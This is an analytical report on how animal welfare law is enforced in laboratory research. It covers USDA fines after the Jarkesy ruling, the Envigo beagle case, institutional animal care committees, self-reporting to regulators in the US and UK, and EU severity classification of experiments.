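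The ruling closest to the Animal Welfare Act concerns the Horse Protection Act, which targets people who deliberately make show horses' legs sore. In August 2025, a federal court in North Carolina held that USDA could pursue a horse owner named Manis in its own tribunal because the agency's claim was not enough like a common-law one, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules against horse owner's constitutional challenge to USDA adjudication structure*. The foundation, a law firm that campaigns against in-house agency tribunals, is also suing on behalf of the Wilsons, a family that denies violating the Animal Welfare Act itself.

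USDA appears reluctant to test its powers in court. According to Courthouse News, a government lawyer at a hearing in the Manis case said the department no longer wanted a penalty above $20, so the court did not need to decide the jury question, and warned that a ruling would be "enormously consequential". In April 2026 the department permanently dropped another horse case that the Pacific Legal Foundation had challenged. Avoiding a precedent is an obvious possible reason, though the department may have had others.

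Congress could remove the doubt by letting USDA seek fines in federal court. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Supreme Court also accepted a system in which an agency proposes a fine but must prove its case to a jury before collecting. USDA probably could not copy this without a change in the law, since the Animal Welfare Act makes the department's orders final unless the facility appeals.

### Did the ruling cause the fall?

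The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, counted 63 fines in the 14 months before *Jarkesy* and five in the 14 months after. Warnings rose from 66 to 91 percent of all enforcement actions. According to Faunalytics, the institute's researchers used APHIS's public database and filled gaps from two legal archives. Faunalytics notes that the study shows a correlation and cannot prove that *Jarkesy* caused the change.

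The first count partly reflects an unusual peak. APHIS issued 38 fines between 20 January and 26 June 2024, compared with between 8 and 22 in each of the earlier periods since the pandemic, which lasted about five or seven months. Two ordinary periods would therefore have produced roughly 16 to 44 fines, which is still far more than five.

The ruling is a likelier explanation for the lack of fines than a shortage of staff. APHIS issued only four fines between late June 2024 and 19 January 2025, before the staff losses that had reached 15 inspectors and supervisors by March. If staffing had been the main problem, warnings and new cases should have fallen too, but in 2025 cases rose by 15 percent and warnings doubled. Short staffing may still have contributed later, because fines take more legal work than warnings. Congress provided $37.25 million for enforcing the Act in 2026, and the spending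 bill for 2027 keeps the same amount, according to Humane World Action Fund (2026).

The decline began before the change of president in January 2025, though that change may have prolonged it. The department told Courthouse News that it "continues to assess its authorities in light of the decision" and that warnings can be useful. No court has barred it from issuing fines under the Animal Welfare Act, so the halt is partly a policy choice about how to respond to *Jarkesy*.

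The ruling also does not explain why licence suspensions and revocations fell from 16 to 3, because *Jarkesy* was about fines and USDA can still take away a breeder's licence. That part of the decline must be due to policy, staffing or general legal caution.

USDA has since resumed taking action against dog breeders' licences. On 18 February 2026 it announced a joint campaign with the Justice Department and two other departments. Within five days, dvm360's *Multiple US agencies join forces to crack down on chronic dog welfare* (2026) reported that USDA had cancelled, denied, suspended or revoked the licences of six breeders. USDA had also filed cases against two others and referred to the Justice Department a facility that kept turning inspectors away. The six licence actions are twice the number of suspensions and revocations in the 2025 fiscal year, but the 2025 figure may exclude denials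 and cancellations. USDA cannot use any of these licence measures against a laboratory. The Justice Department promised to train prosecutors and to help pay for the care of seized animals.

### Envigo

The largest penalty in the Act's history came from a criminal case against Envigo, which bred beagles for research at a site in Cumberland County, Virginia. Inspectors cited the site more than 60 times within a year, but USDA did not fine the company or confiscate any dogs during that time, according to the Animal Welfare Institute.

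In May 2022 federal agents searched the site for several days as part of an investigation led by USDA's Inspector General and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Justice Department secured the surrender of more than 4,000 beagles that year. In June 2024 one Envigo company admitted conspiring to violate the Animal Welfare Act by failing to provide adequate veterinary care, enough staff and safe living conditions. A sister company admitted conspiring to violate the Clean Water Act, because its neglected treatment plant had released large amounts of poorly treated wastewater into a local waterway, which also affected the dogs' health.

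The court sentenced both companies in October 2024. The total of more than $35 million breaks down as follows, according to the Justice Department's *Animal Breeder Pleads Guilty to Animal Welfare and Pollution Crimes*:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fine for the animal welfare offence | $11 million |
| Fine for the water offence | $11 million |
| Improvements to facilities and staffing beyond the Act's standards | at least $7 million |
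| National Fish and Wildlife Foundation | $3.5 million |
| Humane Society of the United States, for help with the investigation | about $1.9 million |
| Virginia Animal Fighting Task Force | about $1.1 million |

The sentence also included at least three years of probation and an outside compliance monitor paid for by the company, according to the Justice Department's *Animal Breeder Sentenced in Animal Welfare and Water Pollution Crimes*. The plea agreement bars Envigo's parent company, Inotiv, and its subsidiaries from breeding or selling dogs, but they may still experiment on dogs and breed other species, including monkeys.

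The Animal Welfare Institute points out that $11 million was less than 1.3 percent of Inotiv's reported assets and argues that USDA could have fined the company far more. The maximum fine depends on how USDA counts violations. At the statutory limit of $10,000 per violation per day, sixty violations lasting one day each would have allowed a fine of up to $600,000, while one violation for each of 4,000 dogs would have allowed $40 million for a single day. USDA has not usually counted so aggressively, so a civil case would probably have cost Envigo much less than the criminal one did.

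Inspectors found and recorded problems at Envigo, so detection was not the main failure. But the dogs stayed there until criminal investigators arrived. Few cases lead to a criminal investigation, and this one also involved river pollution.

### What a violation costs on average

A facility that treats fines purely as a business cost could estimate them like this:

expected fine = chance of detection × chance of a fine once detected × size of the fine

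The campaign group NAVS (2025) examined 78 laboratories with violations in 2024 and found that four (5 percent) had been fined for them. The average settlement under the Act that year was about $11,800. Nobody has measured what share of laboratory violations inspectors detect, so the first row below assumes they detect half. The next three rows each change one number.

| Scenario | Chance of detection | Chance of a fine | Size of fine | Expected fine |
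|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2024 | 50% | 5% | $11,800 | $295 |
| Inspectors miss nothing | 100% | 5% | $11,800 | $590 |
| APHIS stops discounting | 50% | 5% | $84,300 | $2,108 |
| APHIS fines half of violators | 50% | 50% | $11,800 | $2,950 |
| No fines at all | 50% | 0% | – | $0 |

The $84,300 estimate depends on the 86 percent discount of 2012 still applying in 2024. The average settlement also includes those with kennels and zoos, and laboratories may pay more than the average.

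A laboratory that saved $5,000 by leaving a weekend shift unstaffed would save more than the expected fine in every row. The bottom row is closest to the recent situation, since the Animal Welfare Institute found no fines against research facilities between the *Jarkesy* ruling and August 2025. If violations are never fined, better inspection cannot raise the expected fine.

Facilities have reasons to comply besides fines. Most people who work with animals do not want them to suffer, and a public citation can embarrass a university or upset its donors. A very bad breeder also faces a small chance of a prosecution like Envigo's. These pressures probably matter more than $295 to a well-known institution, but they are weaker for an obscure company whose customers never read inspection reports.

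### Should education come before fines?

USDA's case for starting with a deadline or a warning is reasonable. Correcting a problem within a week helps an animal more than fining its owner a year later, and in 2011 APHIS took an average of 632 days to investigate a case and act on it. By 2014 it had cut the average to 328 days, which is still a long time for a sick dog to wait. A heavy fine can also take money that a small kennel needs for repairs.

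Leniency may also encourage laboratories to report their own violations. A Missouri laboratory reported that a technician had left a chinchilla in a cage that went through a washer, where water of at least 180°F (82°C) killed it. APHIS took a quarter off the fine, partly because the laboratory had reported the death and changed its procedures, and charged $3,000. The USDA Office of Inspector General objected to the reduction because the animal had suffered and the laboratory had been especially negligent, but agreed in principle that self-reporting should count. If laboratories expected the maximum fine every time, some would not report accidents that inspectors were unlikely to discover.

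USDA can also cite the rise in breeder compliance that it reports for 2015 to 2025, but this is weak evidence of how well education works on its own. Even if the whole rise is real, it took place mostly in years when APHIS still issued fines.

Critics reply that APHIS has long tried education and that the worst facilities do not respond to it. The Inspector General concluded in 2010 that the agency was relying on education, without enough enforcement, to improve dealers' compliance. Of the 78 laboratories in the NAVS report, 29 had also appeared in the previous year's edition, according to Faunalytics' *Audit Reveals Widespread Animal Suffering In U.S. Labs*. Some repetition is expected, because a university with thousands of animals will have more accidents than an equally careful small laboratory. Alpha Genesis's record is harder to excuse, since in 2024 it received its third official warning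 in ten years, this time over the preventable deaths of 22 monkeys.

The critics have the better argument about repeat offenders, though not about first offences. A warning works partly because harsher action may follow, and no laboratory has faced any since mid-2024. Goldie's Act, a bill before Congress, would require USDA to inspect more often and to penalise violations. Those penalties could face the same constitutional challenge as the current ones unless Congress also lets the department take its cases to a jury.

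## Can a laboratory's own animal care committee police it?

APHIS has almost stopped fining laboratories and visits most of them about once a year, so day-to-day control of US animal experiments falls largely to the laboratories' own animal care committees. These committees probably make many experiments less painful, but they rarely reject one, and they have often failed to check whether researchers do what they said they would.

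### Members and powers

The Act requires at least three members, but the minimum is five for research funded by the Public Health Service, the group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. Besides the veterinarian and the outsider, these larger committees must include a scientist who works with animals and a member whose main concerns are not scientific, such as a lawyer or a priest. One person can be both the outsider and the non-scientist. Someone who fills both roles alone is at high risk of intimidation, according to *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*.

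Chief executives can delegate the job of appointing committee members. Arkansas Tech University's *Institutional Animal Care & Use Committee* explains that the president has given it to the "institutional official", the senior manager who receives the committee's reports under federal rules. The committee there therefore reports problems to the person who appoints its members.

Under the current rules, set out in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, a committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it. Managers can block a project the committee has approved but cannot approve one it has refused. The committee can also excuse a researcher from most of the detailed requirements if the researcher gives an acceptable written reason. The only requirement it apparently cannot waive is the ban on paralysing an animal without anaesthetic, according to *Influence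 of animal pain and distress on judgments of animal research justifiability*.

### An invented protocol

Suppose a university researcher wants to test a new arthritis drug on 24 rabbits. She plans to inflame one knee of each rabbit and give the drug to half of them. The rest would get nothing, not even an ordinary painkiller, because that would hide the effect she wants to measure.

In her written proposal, or protocol, she has to explain why she needs rabbits and why she needs 24, describe each procedure, and say how she will kill the animals. Because the experiment would cause more than slight pain, she must also consult a veterinarian, describe where she searched for alternatives, and justify withholding pain relief.

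A coordinator checks that the form is complete, and a veterinarian reads it before the committee does. Many committees include this step, according to *Everything about IACUC* (2016). The veterinarian notices that the protocol sets no limit on suffering, so the researcher adds a rule that any rabbit that stops eating for a day will get a painkiller and leave the study.

Every committee member receives a list of pending protocols, and any member can require the full committee to discuss one. If nobody does, the chair picks at least one qualified member to review the protocol. A designated reviewer can approve it, require changes or send it to the full committee, but cannot reject it. At Saginaw Valley State University, one class of protocol passes if no member asks for a full review within five working days.

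In this case the committee's lawyer asks for a meeting, and eight of the eleven members attend, including the researcher. She may answer questions about her project but may not vote or count towards the quorum, so approval needs votes from four of the other seven. Her colleagues tell her to try the method on four rabbits first and to recalculate how many she needs. She comes back with a total of 20, and the committee approves the new version, which will look the same in the statistics as a protocol that nobody changed.

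At least two committee members must take part in each half-yearly inspection. On the day they come, the rabbits are in clean cages and nobody is experimenting. The members find an out-of-date cleaning log, record a minor deficiency and set a date for fixing it. If the fault had threatened the animals' health and the university had missed the deadline, the committee would have had to tell APHIS within 15 business days.

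This university also employs a monitor to compare laboratory records with approved protocols (post-approval monitoring). The monitor finds that the researcher used 31 rabbits and that two of them stopped eating but got no painkiller. The committee meets and votes to suspend the experiment. The institutional official must then take corrective action and report it to APHIS and any federal agency that funds the work. Without the monitor, the committee would have found out only if a technician complained or an inspector read the right notebook.

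### Do committees agree with each other?

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested 50 US committees by taking three animal behaviour protocols from each and having a committee at another institution review each of the 150 again. According to Grantome's summary, the study's grant plan called for assigning protocols at random, so nobody should have picked friendly or hostile reviewers.

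The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee turned a protocol down, the other had usually approved it. Reviewers also judged 61 percent of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing in their reasons for the type or number of animals.

According to a note printed alongside the *Report of the UK Animal Procedures Committee for 2000*, the second committees tended to be harsher, which explains only part of the disagreement. They also probably worked from the paper alone, whereas a home committee can ask the researcher what an unclear paragraph means.

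The finding may also rest on too few rejections. Committees in the study approved 98 percent of their own protocols. If that rate holds for the 150 in the sample, the home committees rejected only about three, and a statistical test could easily miss real agreement on so few. The low marks are harder to dismiss, because they were given to protocols that the home committees had nearly always approved.

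Later research has not settled the matter. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 studies from December 2012 to June 2024, and none explained why committees differ. *Protecting Canada's Lab Animals* describes a study of four Canadian universities which found that committee members understood the same ethical standards quite differently.

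Some disagreement is normal when small groups judge hard ethical questions, a point *Institutional Review Board Assessment* makes about the boards that review research on people. But if one committee would refuse an experiment that another would allow, the animals' protection depends partly on where the researcher works.

### What a 98 percent approval rate means

Committees' high approval rate is weak evidence that they approve protocols without scrutiny, though critics often treat it as proof. Suppose two committees each approve 98 of 100 protocols, but the first changes nothing while the second insists on better pain relief in 40 of them. The second does far more for the animals with the same approval rate. Researchers may also avoid submitting protocols they expect a strict committee to refuse, and the rules raise the rate by letting a single reviewer approve a protocol but not reject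 it.

Milford and colleagues reviewed 12 studies, some of which used transcripts of 87 discussions at ten US committees. Across the studies, committees paid most attention to refinement, which means making experiments less painful, and least to replacing animals altogether. Members said in surveys that they searched thoroughly for alternatives, but the transcripts and application forms showed only occasional discussion of them. Committees also talked about harms more than benefits, and US committees rarely assessed whether an experiment was scientifically sound.

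Even a diligent committee of this kind will approve nearly every proposal, because it mostly considers how an experiment should be done and seldom whether to do it. This is partly because the Act does not require committees to judge scientific merit except where it bears on animal welfare, and the regulations generally bar them from prescribing research methods.

Inspection citations are better evidence of careless review than the approval rate. Between the 2009 and 2011 fiscal years, APHIS inspectors cited 288 research facilities for 566 failures in protocol review, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General. Some protocols did not fully describe what would happen to the animals, and others did not specify how researchers would kill them. A committee should catch such omissions even if it misses subtle flaws in a study's design. The audit does not include the number of protocols the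 inspectors read, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it.

Workload may be part of the reason. Seoul National University's committee receives about 1,000 new protocols a year and has 24 people to review them, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use*. Even with one reviewer per protocol, each person would review about 42 a year on top of a normal job.

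A university could test its own committee cheaply. It could compare the first and final versions of a sample of protocols to see how much pain the changes would prevent, or submit a few fake protocols with deliberate errors and count how many the committee catches.

### Checking what happens after approval

APHIS surveyed 40 of its veterinary inspectors and nine supervisors, all of whom replied, for its *USDA Employee Survey on the Effectiveness of IACUC Regulations* (2000). Of the inspectors who answered the question, 94 percent thought the committee rules had improved animals' welfare. They rated committees well for setting up procedures and less well for monitoring and follow-through. They estimated that 350 to 400 of the more than 1,200 facilities had trouble checking whether researchers kept to their protocols. These are opinions from people who enforce the rules, but 70 percent of all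 the inspectors had at least eight years' experience of laboratories, and few others had seen so many committees at work.

Auditors found the same weakness twice more. One California committee approved an antibody project that needed about 80 rabbits, but the researchers used 1,024, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *APHIS Animal Care Program Inspection and Enforcement Activities* (2005). The auditors blamed weak monitoring on high turnover, poor training and a rule that required facility reviews only every six months. They noted that 33 of the 50 laboratories with the most violations were educational institutions, and suggested that university committees were less effective. That inference is shaky because universities run more projects and so have more chances to break the rules.

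The 2014 audit counted violations that inspectors had linked to committees over three years, during which an average of 1,117 research facilities were registered. Some facilities appear in several rows.

| Area | Facilities cited | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol review | 288 | 566 |
| Veterinary care | 277 | 456 |
| Half-yearly inspections | 118 | 173 |
| Annual reports | 67 | 86 |
| Departures from protocols | 46 | 57 |
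| Yearly review of projects | 31 | 41 |
| **Total** | **531** | **1,379** |

Nearly half of all facilities had at least one of these violations. The total somewhat overstates the committees' own failings, since a third of the violations concern veterinary care, which is also the job of the facility's veterinarian.

The 57 departures from protocols are almost certainly an undercount. Inspectors visited about once a year, often when no experiment was under way, and 18 of the 20 inspectors in the audit had skipped some of the protocols or annual reports they should have reviewed. One inspector occasionally found violations that most of her colleagues would have missed, by comparing protocols with the laboratory records of animals that were no longer there.

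Some of the departures were serious. At a North Carolina facility, the committee had approved giving diabetes to 10 rabbits. The researcher used 46, and 21 of them died. In Maryland, researchers dropped chili flakes into an animal's eyes to make them water, although the protocol said to place a few on its cheek.

Post-approval monitoring aims to catch such cases. Of the 29 facilities the auditors visited, 19 had a programme for it. The auditors wanted APHIS to add it to the regulation that required committees to review every project at least once a year. APHIS agreed with the aim but objected that changing a regulation takes a long time.

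Seven years later, APHIS removed the yearly review instead of strengthening it. APHIS's *AWA Research Facility Registration Updates, Reviews, and Reports* (2021) requires committees to give each project a complete review at least every three years. Congress had asked federal agencies to cut paperwork for researchers, and the three-year interval matches the rule for federally funded work. Two commenters on the proposal cited the 2014 audit as a reason to keep the yearly review. Another feared that a committee might not hear about extra procedures or deaths until the third year.

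APHIS called the yearly review redundant, since researchers must already get approval for significant changes and committees must review the whole animal programme every six months. But the yearly review matters most when researchers don't ask for approval, as the North Carolina researcher didn't. The six-monthly reviews depend on inspections that 118 facilities had skipped, left incomplete or done late. APHIS has a better point about privately funded research, which could continue for decades under the old rule without a full reassessment. But the agency could have added a complete review every three years and kept the yearly one.

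### The conflict of interest

Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, used records requests to obtain lists of animal care committee members from the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding. At the 21 with complete lists, animal researchers made up 67 percent of the committee on average, veterinarians 15 percent, outsiders 10 percent and the institution's own non-scientists 8 percent. Animal researchers also chaired more than nine in ten of these committees. The University of Alabama at Birmingham listed no outsider, though the law requires one.

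Hansen and colleagues argue that researchers on a committee have an interest in keeping one another's goodwill. A scientist who blocks a colleague's project may later need that colleague's vote, and votes are not anonymous. The rules exclude members with a conflicting interest, and give personal involvement in the project as the example, but do not mention friendship or a shared department. The institution also earns grant money from the experiments. In one survey that Milford and colleagues reviewed, some members admitted joining to keep the committee from obstructing their own research.

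Chandna worked for PETA, which opposes animal experiments, but the membership figures come from the institutions' own filings. A larger limitation is that the study counted members without examining their decisions. Hansen and colleagues left it to others to find out whether committees with fewer researchers decide differently.

Outside members might not police a laboratory better. In the US transcripts, scientists were more likely than other members to question the choice of species, the number of animals and the skill of the research team. In a Swedish study, lay members nominated by political parties gave less weight to signs of suffering, relative to the number of animals used, than researchers and animal welfare representatives did. Adding outsiders would weaken the incentive to protect colleagues, but a committee made up mostly of laypeople might not notice that a dose of pain relief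 is too low.

### What insiders can do that visitors cannot

The case for in-house committees is that their members know the work, are there all year and have their colleagues' trust. A surgeon can tell from a protocol that the anaesthetic will wear off too early. A veterinarian who passes the same cages every morning will notice a rabbit that has stopped eating. A technician may tell her about a problem he would never mention to a federal inspector, because he expects her to fix it without ending anyone's career. Before APHIS inspectors arrived at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, staff had found all three of the incidents that the agency cited in February 2025.

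An inspectorate with fewer than 130 people could not replace these advantages. They matter most when everyone at the institution wants the same thing, such as better pain relief that doesn't spoil the results, and much less when the committee has to stop a well-funded project or discipline a senior professor. In those cases, a technician who trusts the veterinarian may also worry about his job, and the committee's expertise doesn't help if its members are unwilling to use it.

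A sensible compromise would keep scientists and veterinarians on the committee but reduce their majority and let someone other than the chief executive choose the outside members. Other countries already do some of this. According to Hansen and colleagues, laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside must fill half the seats in Sweden and a third in Australia. Local political parties and animal welfare organisations choose Sweden's lay members, according to *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*.

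### The European split

Under Directive 2010/63, the competent authority decides whether to permit an experiment after evaluating its design, harms and benefits. The in-house animal-welfare body instead gives staff daily advice on housing, care and ways to use fewer animals or hurt them less. It also follows the progress of projects and helps set up internal monitoring. Its members must include the people responsible for the animals' care and, if the establishment carries out experiments, a scientist. It also takes advice from the designated veterinarian.

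Under this arrangement, the researcher's colleagues no longer decide whether to approve an experiment, and someone has to ask whether it is worth doing. But independence does not guarantee good reasoning. A pilot study of 18 documents from six Swedish committees, which Milford and colleagues reviewed, found that the committees often gave vague reasons for their decisions.

The European arrangement also gives the people closest to the animals less power. If the researcher with the rabbits worked in an EU country, her animal-welfare body could notice that she had used 31 and tell her to stop. But the directive gives it no power to suspend her project, so it would have to persuade her managers or the competent authority to suspend it.

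## Can regulators rely on what laboratories report about themselves?

Laboratories tell regulators which rules they have broken and how much their animals have suffered, and outsiders can rarely see either for themselves. In Britain, self-reports account for most of the breaches the regulator knows about, but they reveal little about laboratories that miss their own mistakes or keep quiet about them. Reports of suffering are good enough to identify the worst experiments, but much less reliable for separating mild experiments from moderate ones, which together make up nearly nine-tenths of the EU total.

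### What US institutions must tell OLAW

Institutions that do animal research with US public health funding must promptly tell OLAW about serious or continuing breaches of its policy, serious departures from the national guide on laboratory animal care, and any project their animal care committee suspends. NIH's *Notice on Update to Guidance on Prompt Reporting to OLAW* (2026) lists examples, including starting an experiment without approval and failing to monitor animals as they recover from surgery. An institution does not normally have to report that a few mice drowned because bedding jammed a water valve, but it must if this happens often. Reports go to OLAW through the institutional official, so one senior manager could hold them back.

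OLAW closes most cases once the institution corrects the problem. It can also demand regular follow-up reports, visit the site or withdraw its approval of the whole animal programme, but its *Reporting Noncompliance* describes such steps as uncommon. The law requires NIH to suspend or revoke a grant only if the institution has had a reasonable chance to fix the problem and has done nothing.

OLAW publishes a model letter about an invented researcher who made ground squirrels hibernate without the committee's approval, killing some of them. The researcher expresses regret, promises that staff will follow approved protocols, and then gets approval for the procedure. An institution that expects such an outcome has little to fear from reporting a violation.

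*Top Noncompliances from an OLAW, USDA, and AAALAC Perspective* (Morse, Tubbs and Wolff, 2022) lists the three problems that institutions report most often: mistakes with anaesthesia or pain relief, mistakes with euthanasia, and animals left without food or water. In one example, a laboratory worker gassed a cage of mice but skipped the second step that makes sure they are dead, and some were found alive in the carcass refrigerator later that day.

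Only 1 percent of the incidents reported in 2021 concerned the animal care committee's own work. Yet the rules on these committees were the third most common subject of APHIS citations at laboratories that year. The two agencies sort incidents differently, but the contrast suggests that committees report researchers' mistakes more readily than their own.

COGR, an association of US research institutions, argued in 2023 that universities report too many trivial events, which makes serious ones harder to spot. NIH has since added three reporting exemptions, including one for expired drugs that nobody gave to an animal. PETA (2023) argues that universities probably commit more violations than they report. Both could be right, because a university may report every broken thermostat and still never learn that a student skipped the painkillers. Many reports do describe serious events. *Noncompliance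 with Public Health Service (PHS) policy on humane care and use*, an older analysis of three months of reports, found that 75 percent of the incidents ended in an animal's death.

### Britain's regulator

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, part of the UK Home Office, licenses 134 establishments in England, Scotland and Wales. In 2024 it confirmed and closed 146 cases of noncompliance at 45 of them. The Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* shows how the unit learned of each:

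| Source of the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment reported a possible breach | 101 | 69% |
| Project licence holder reported exceeding a limit in the licence | 36 | 25% |
| Audit | 4 | 3% |
| Unit's licensing team | 3 | 2% |
| Other | 2 | 1% |

The second row comes from licence holders' duty to notify the unit when an animal suffers, or is likely to suffer, more than the project licence allows, or when they break another of the licence's controls. They sent 2,466 of these notices in 2024, and most did not lead to a confirmed breach. Laboratories supplied the information behind 94 percent of the cases, counting the first two rows together.

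That figure does not show that laboratories are honest, because it would have been higher, about 96 percent, if audits had not found four of the cases.

The unit visited 68 establishments in 2024. Ten of the visits were unannounced and five were remote. It calls the visits audits, although a public authority with legal powers makes them. Four cases from 68 audits is one for every 17, but this rate is rough because some of the cases closed in 2024 may have started with earlier visits.

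Audits find few breaches partly because the unit designed them to assess how well an establishment's systems keep it within the law. In 2021 it began replacing its old inspection programme with these audits, and it stopped assigning inspectors to particular establishments. Auditors still look at animal rooms, but the Home Office describes the work as mainly monitoring and education. An auditor is more likely than an old-style inspector to ask who checks the food on Sundays and who covers when that person is ill, and less likely to find an unfed mouse.

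A good system protects every animal in the building, but staff may not follow the system they describe to an auditor. An auditor who visits for a day will find this harder to spot than an inspector who has known the site for years. The unit's compliance team had four inspectors at the end of 2024, so it could not easily both audit systems and get to know each site. The campaign group Cruelty Free International argued on PoliticsHome that many incidents probably remain hidden without proper inspections. The audit figures are consistent with this, but they cannot show how many incidents the unit misses.

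In three-quarters of the cases the only sanction was advice from an inspector. The unit also sent 36 letters of reprimand and issued two compliance notices, which demand specific changes. It did not suspend or revoke a licence in any of these cases.

Many of the breaches were minor or accidental. In the largest case, a fault in the environmental controls exposed 13,952 mice and 1,625 rats to the wrong temperature and humidity, causing five animals to suffer. Excluding this case, breaches that year involved 6,627 animals rather than 22,204. Imperial College London's *FOI response IMPFOI-24-158, Instances of non-compliance* describes a smaller incident from 2019, in which someone left two animals in a recovery box overnight without food or water. The college reported it, and the regulator reprimanded the licence holder.

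The Home Office counted 189 animals whose welfare suffered because of a breach in 2024, down from 553 the year before. Animal Free Research UK's *Take Action*, a campaign page, reports that at least 542 animals died or had to be killed. Both counts can be right, because the Home Office includes only animals that suffered more than brief, mild pain or distress. A mouse that staff killed painlessly after a mistake would probably not be counted.

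### The price of leniency

Suppose that a laboratory knows about a breach and cares only about penalties. It will report the breach if:

penalty for reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it

If the regulator has a 5 percent chance of discovering a breach, a laboratory has reason to report it only if the penalty for being caught hiding it is more than 20 times the penalty for reporting it. A regulator that rarely visits therefore has to be lenient with laboratories that report their own breaches. Britain does this, and also counts dishonesty against a laboratory when choosing a sanction.

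In December 2017 APHIS went further and published an incentive policy that let inspectors leave some violations out of their reports if the facility had found, reported and corrected them itself. According to a law-firm alert on JD Supra, the policy came under scrutiny because APHIS had introduced it without proposing a formal regulation. APHIS later withdrew it, saying that it no longer matched the agency's approach to documenting violations.

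Under a related practice called "teachable moments", inspectors left minor violations, such as gaps in record-keeping, out of public reports for six years. APHIS ended the practice in 2022 on orders from Congress, according to *USDA must now publicly report all animal welfare violations* (Fobar, 2022). Facilities can still ask for a courtesy visit to get advice. But if the inspector sees a direct noncompliance at a licensed or registered site, APHIS turns the visit into an inspection and cites everything the inspector finds.

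Laboratories can no longer keep a violation off the record by reporting it themselves, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's three citations showed. This may discourage some from coming forward, but the old policy had a worse flaw, because it rewarded disclosure by hiding the violation, so neither the public nor the next inspector could see a pattern. A regulator can waive the penalty and still publish the violation, roughly as the Home Office does when it gives advice and prints a summary of the case.

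Even an honest laboratory can report only the breaches it notices. Surprise visits could test both how much it notices and how much of that it reports. Suppose inspectors find 30 breaches, of which staff already knew about 20 and had reported 15. The laboratory noticed two-thirds of the 30 and reported three-quarters of those it noticed. More leniency might lead it to report more of what it knows, but it would notice more only if it watched its animals more closely.

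### How laboratories record suffering

Under Directive 2010/63, laboratories put every use of an animal into one of four severity classes. The table paraphrases the directive's definitions, which the University of Bergen's *Classification of severity of procedures* also sets out. The percentages cover the EU and Norway and come from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026).

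| Class | What the animal goes through | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | General anaesthesia from which it never wakes | 5.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Mild | Brief mild pain or distress | 48.0% | 44.7% | 51.9% |
| Moderate | Brief moderate, or long-lasting mild, pain or distress | 35.3% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Severe | Severe, or long-lasting moderate, pain or distress | 10.9% | 9.2% | 8.7% |

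Before the project, researchers predict a severity class for each procedure. According to *Assessing harms to animals*, this prediction reflects the worst that any animal in the study is likely to experience and acts as an upper limit. Afterwards, researchers record the severity of what each animal actually experienced.

Laboratory staff record how severely an experiment affects each animal, as in this invented example. A researcher wants to grow tumours in 40 mice. She predicts moderate severity, and the competent authority agrees. Each weekday a technician weighs mouse 17 and scores its coat, posture and movement. On Friday it has lost a little weight. Nobody fills in the score sheet over the weekend. On Monday the mouse is hunched and thin, and the researcher kills it because its score has passed a limit agreed in advance. She reads the score sheet and records the severity as "moderate".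 Her institution includes the mouse in its yearly return, the government adds up the returns, and the Commission publishes the total.

Nobody from outside the institution has looked at the mouse. If it was in severe pain on Sunday, the sheet doesn't show it. Careless monitoring can therefore make an experiment look milder than it was, even when the researcher is honest.

US laboratories use a different set of four categories to sort animals in their annual reports to USDA, according to NAVS. Category B is for animals held but not yet used. Category C covers procedures that cause no more than slight or momentary pain. Category D covers painful procedures with pain relief, and Category E covers painful procedures where the researcher withheld relief because it would have interfered with the results.

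These categories record treatment more than suffering. A guinea pig with a sore paw and one in agony both belong in category E if neither gets a painkiller, while an animal in category D may have received too small a dose. The categories exclude mice and rats bred for research. GAO also found that APHIS's instructions had not ensured consistent reporting of birds and field studies, and APHIS has since acted on both points. But according to slides by Morse and colleagues, APHIS no longer requires the chief executive or the institutional official to sign the annual report.

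### Do assessors agree?

The directive does not specify how to assess severity. Many laboratories use score sheets like the one for mouse 17, but *Evaluation of score parameters for severity assessment of surgery and liver cirrhosis* notes that nobody has properly validated the usual items on these sheets, individually or in combination.

*Navigating Uncertainties*, a guide to assessing genetically altered animals, describes a poll in which 358 people at scientific meetings in four European countries classified the harm blindness causes mice. Half chose mild, 21 percent moderate and 13 percent severe, while 16 percent thought it caused no harm. Two people picked at random from this group would have agreed only about a third of the time. They voted in a lecture without examining any animals, so trained staff examining a mouse might agree more often.

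Studies of real mice suggest that agreement between assessors depends on how obvious the suffering is. In the pilot study *Using photographs for rating severity degrees of clinical appearance in research mice*, assessors could reliably pick out extreme cases but could not tell mild from moderate ones.

The Mouse Grimace Scale, which scores pain from facial features such as narrowed eyes, gave a similar result. In *Reliability of the Mouse Grimace Scale in C57BL/6JRj Mice*, scorers agreed well 150 minutes after anaesthesia but poorly two days later. The drop may be partly statistical, because the measure of agreement compares differences between scorers with differences between mice. It falls when all the mice look nearly normal, even if the scorers are only slightly apart. Experienced scorers did better than beginners, which suggests training would help.

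*Severity Classification of Laboratory Animal Procedures in Two Belgian Academic Institutions* (De Vleeschauwer, Lambaerts and colleagues, 2023) reports that institutions classify the same procedures differently because official guidance is often too vague. The two institutions therefore agreed on a common list of severity classifications for all their procedures. This makes their figures comparable with each other, but the shared list could still be too lenient.

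### What the EU totals can show

The share of uses reported as severe fell from 10.9 percent in 2018 to 8.7 percent in 2023, or from about 976,000 uses to 703,000. This trend is somewhat more believable than changes further down the scale, because assessors are better at recognising extreme suffering. Between 2022 and 2023, the moderate share fell by six percentage points and the mild share rose by seven. This shift may be real, because uses in animal nutrition research rose by 78 percent. But assessors in the photograph study could not tell mild from moderate suffering, and a modest change in how laboratories score would produce the same shift.

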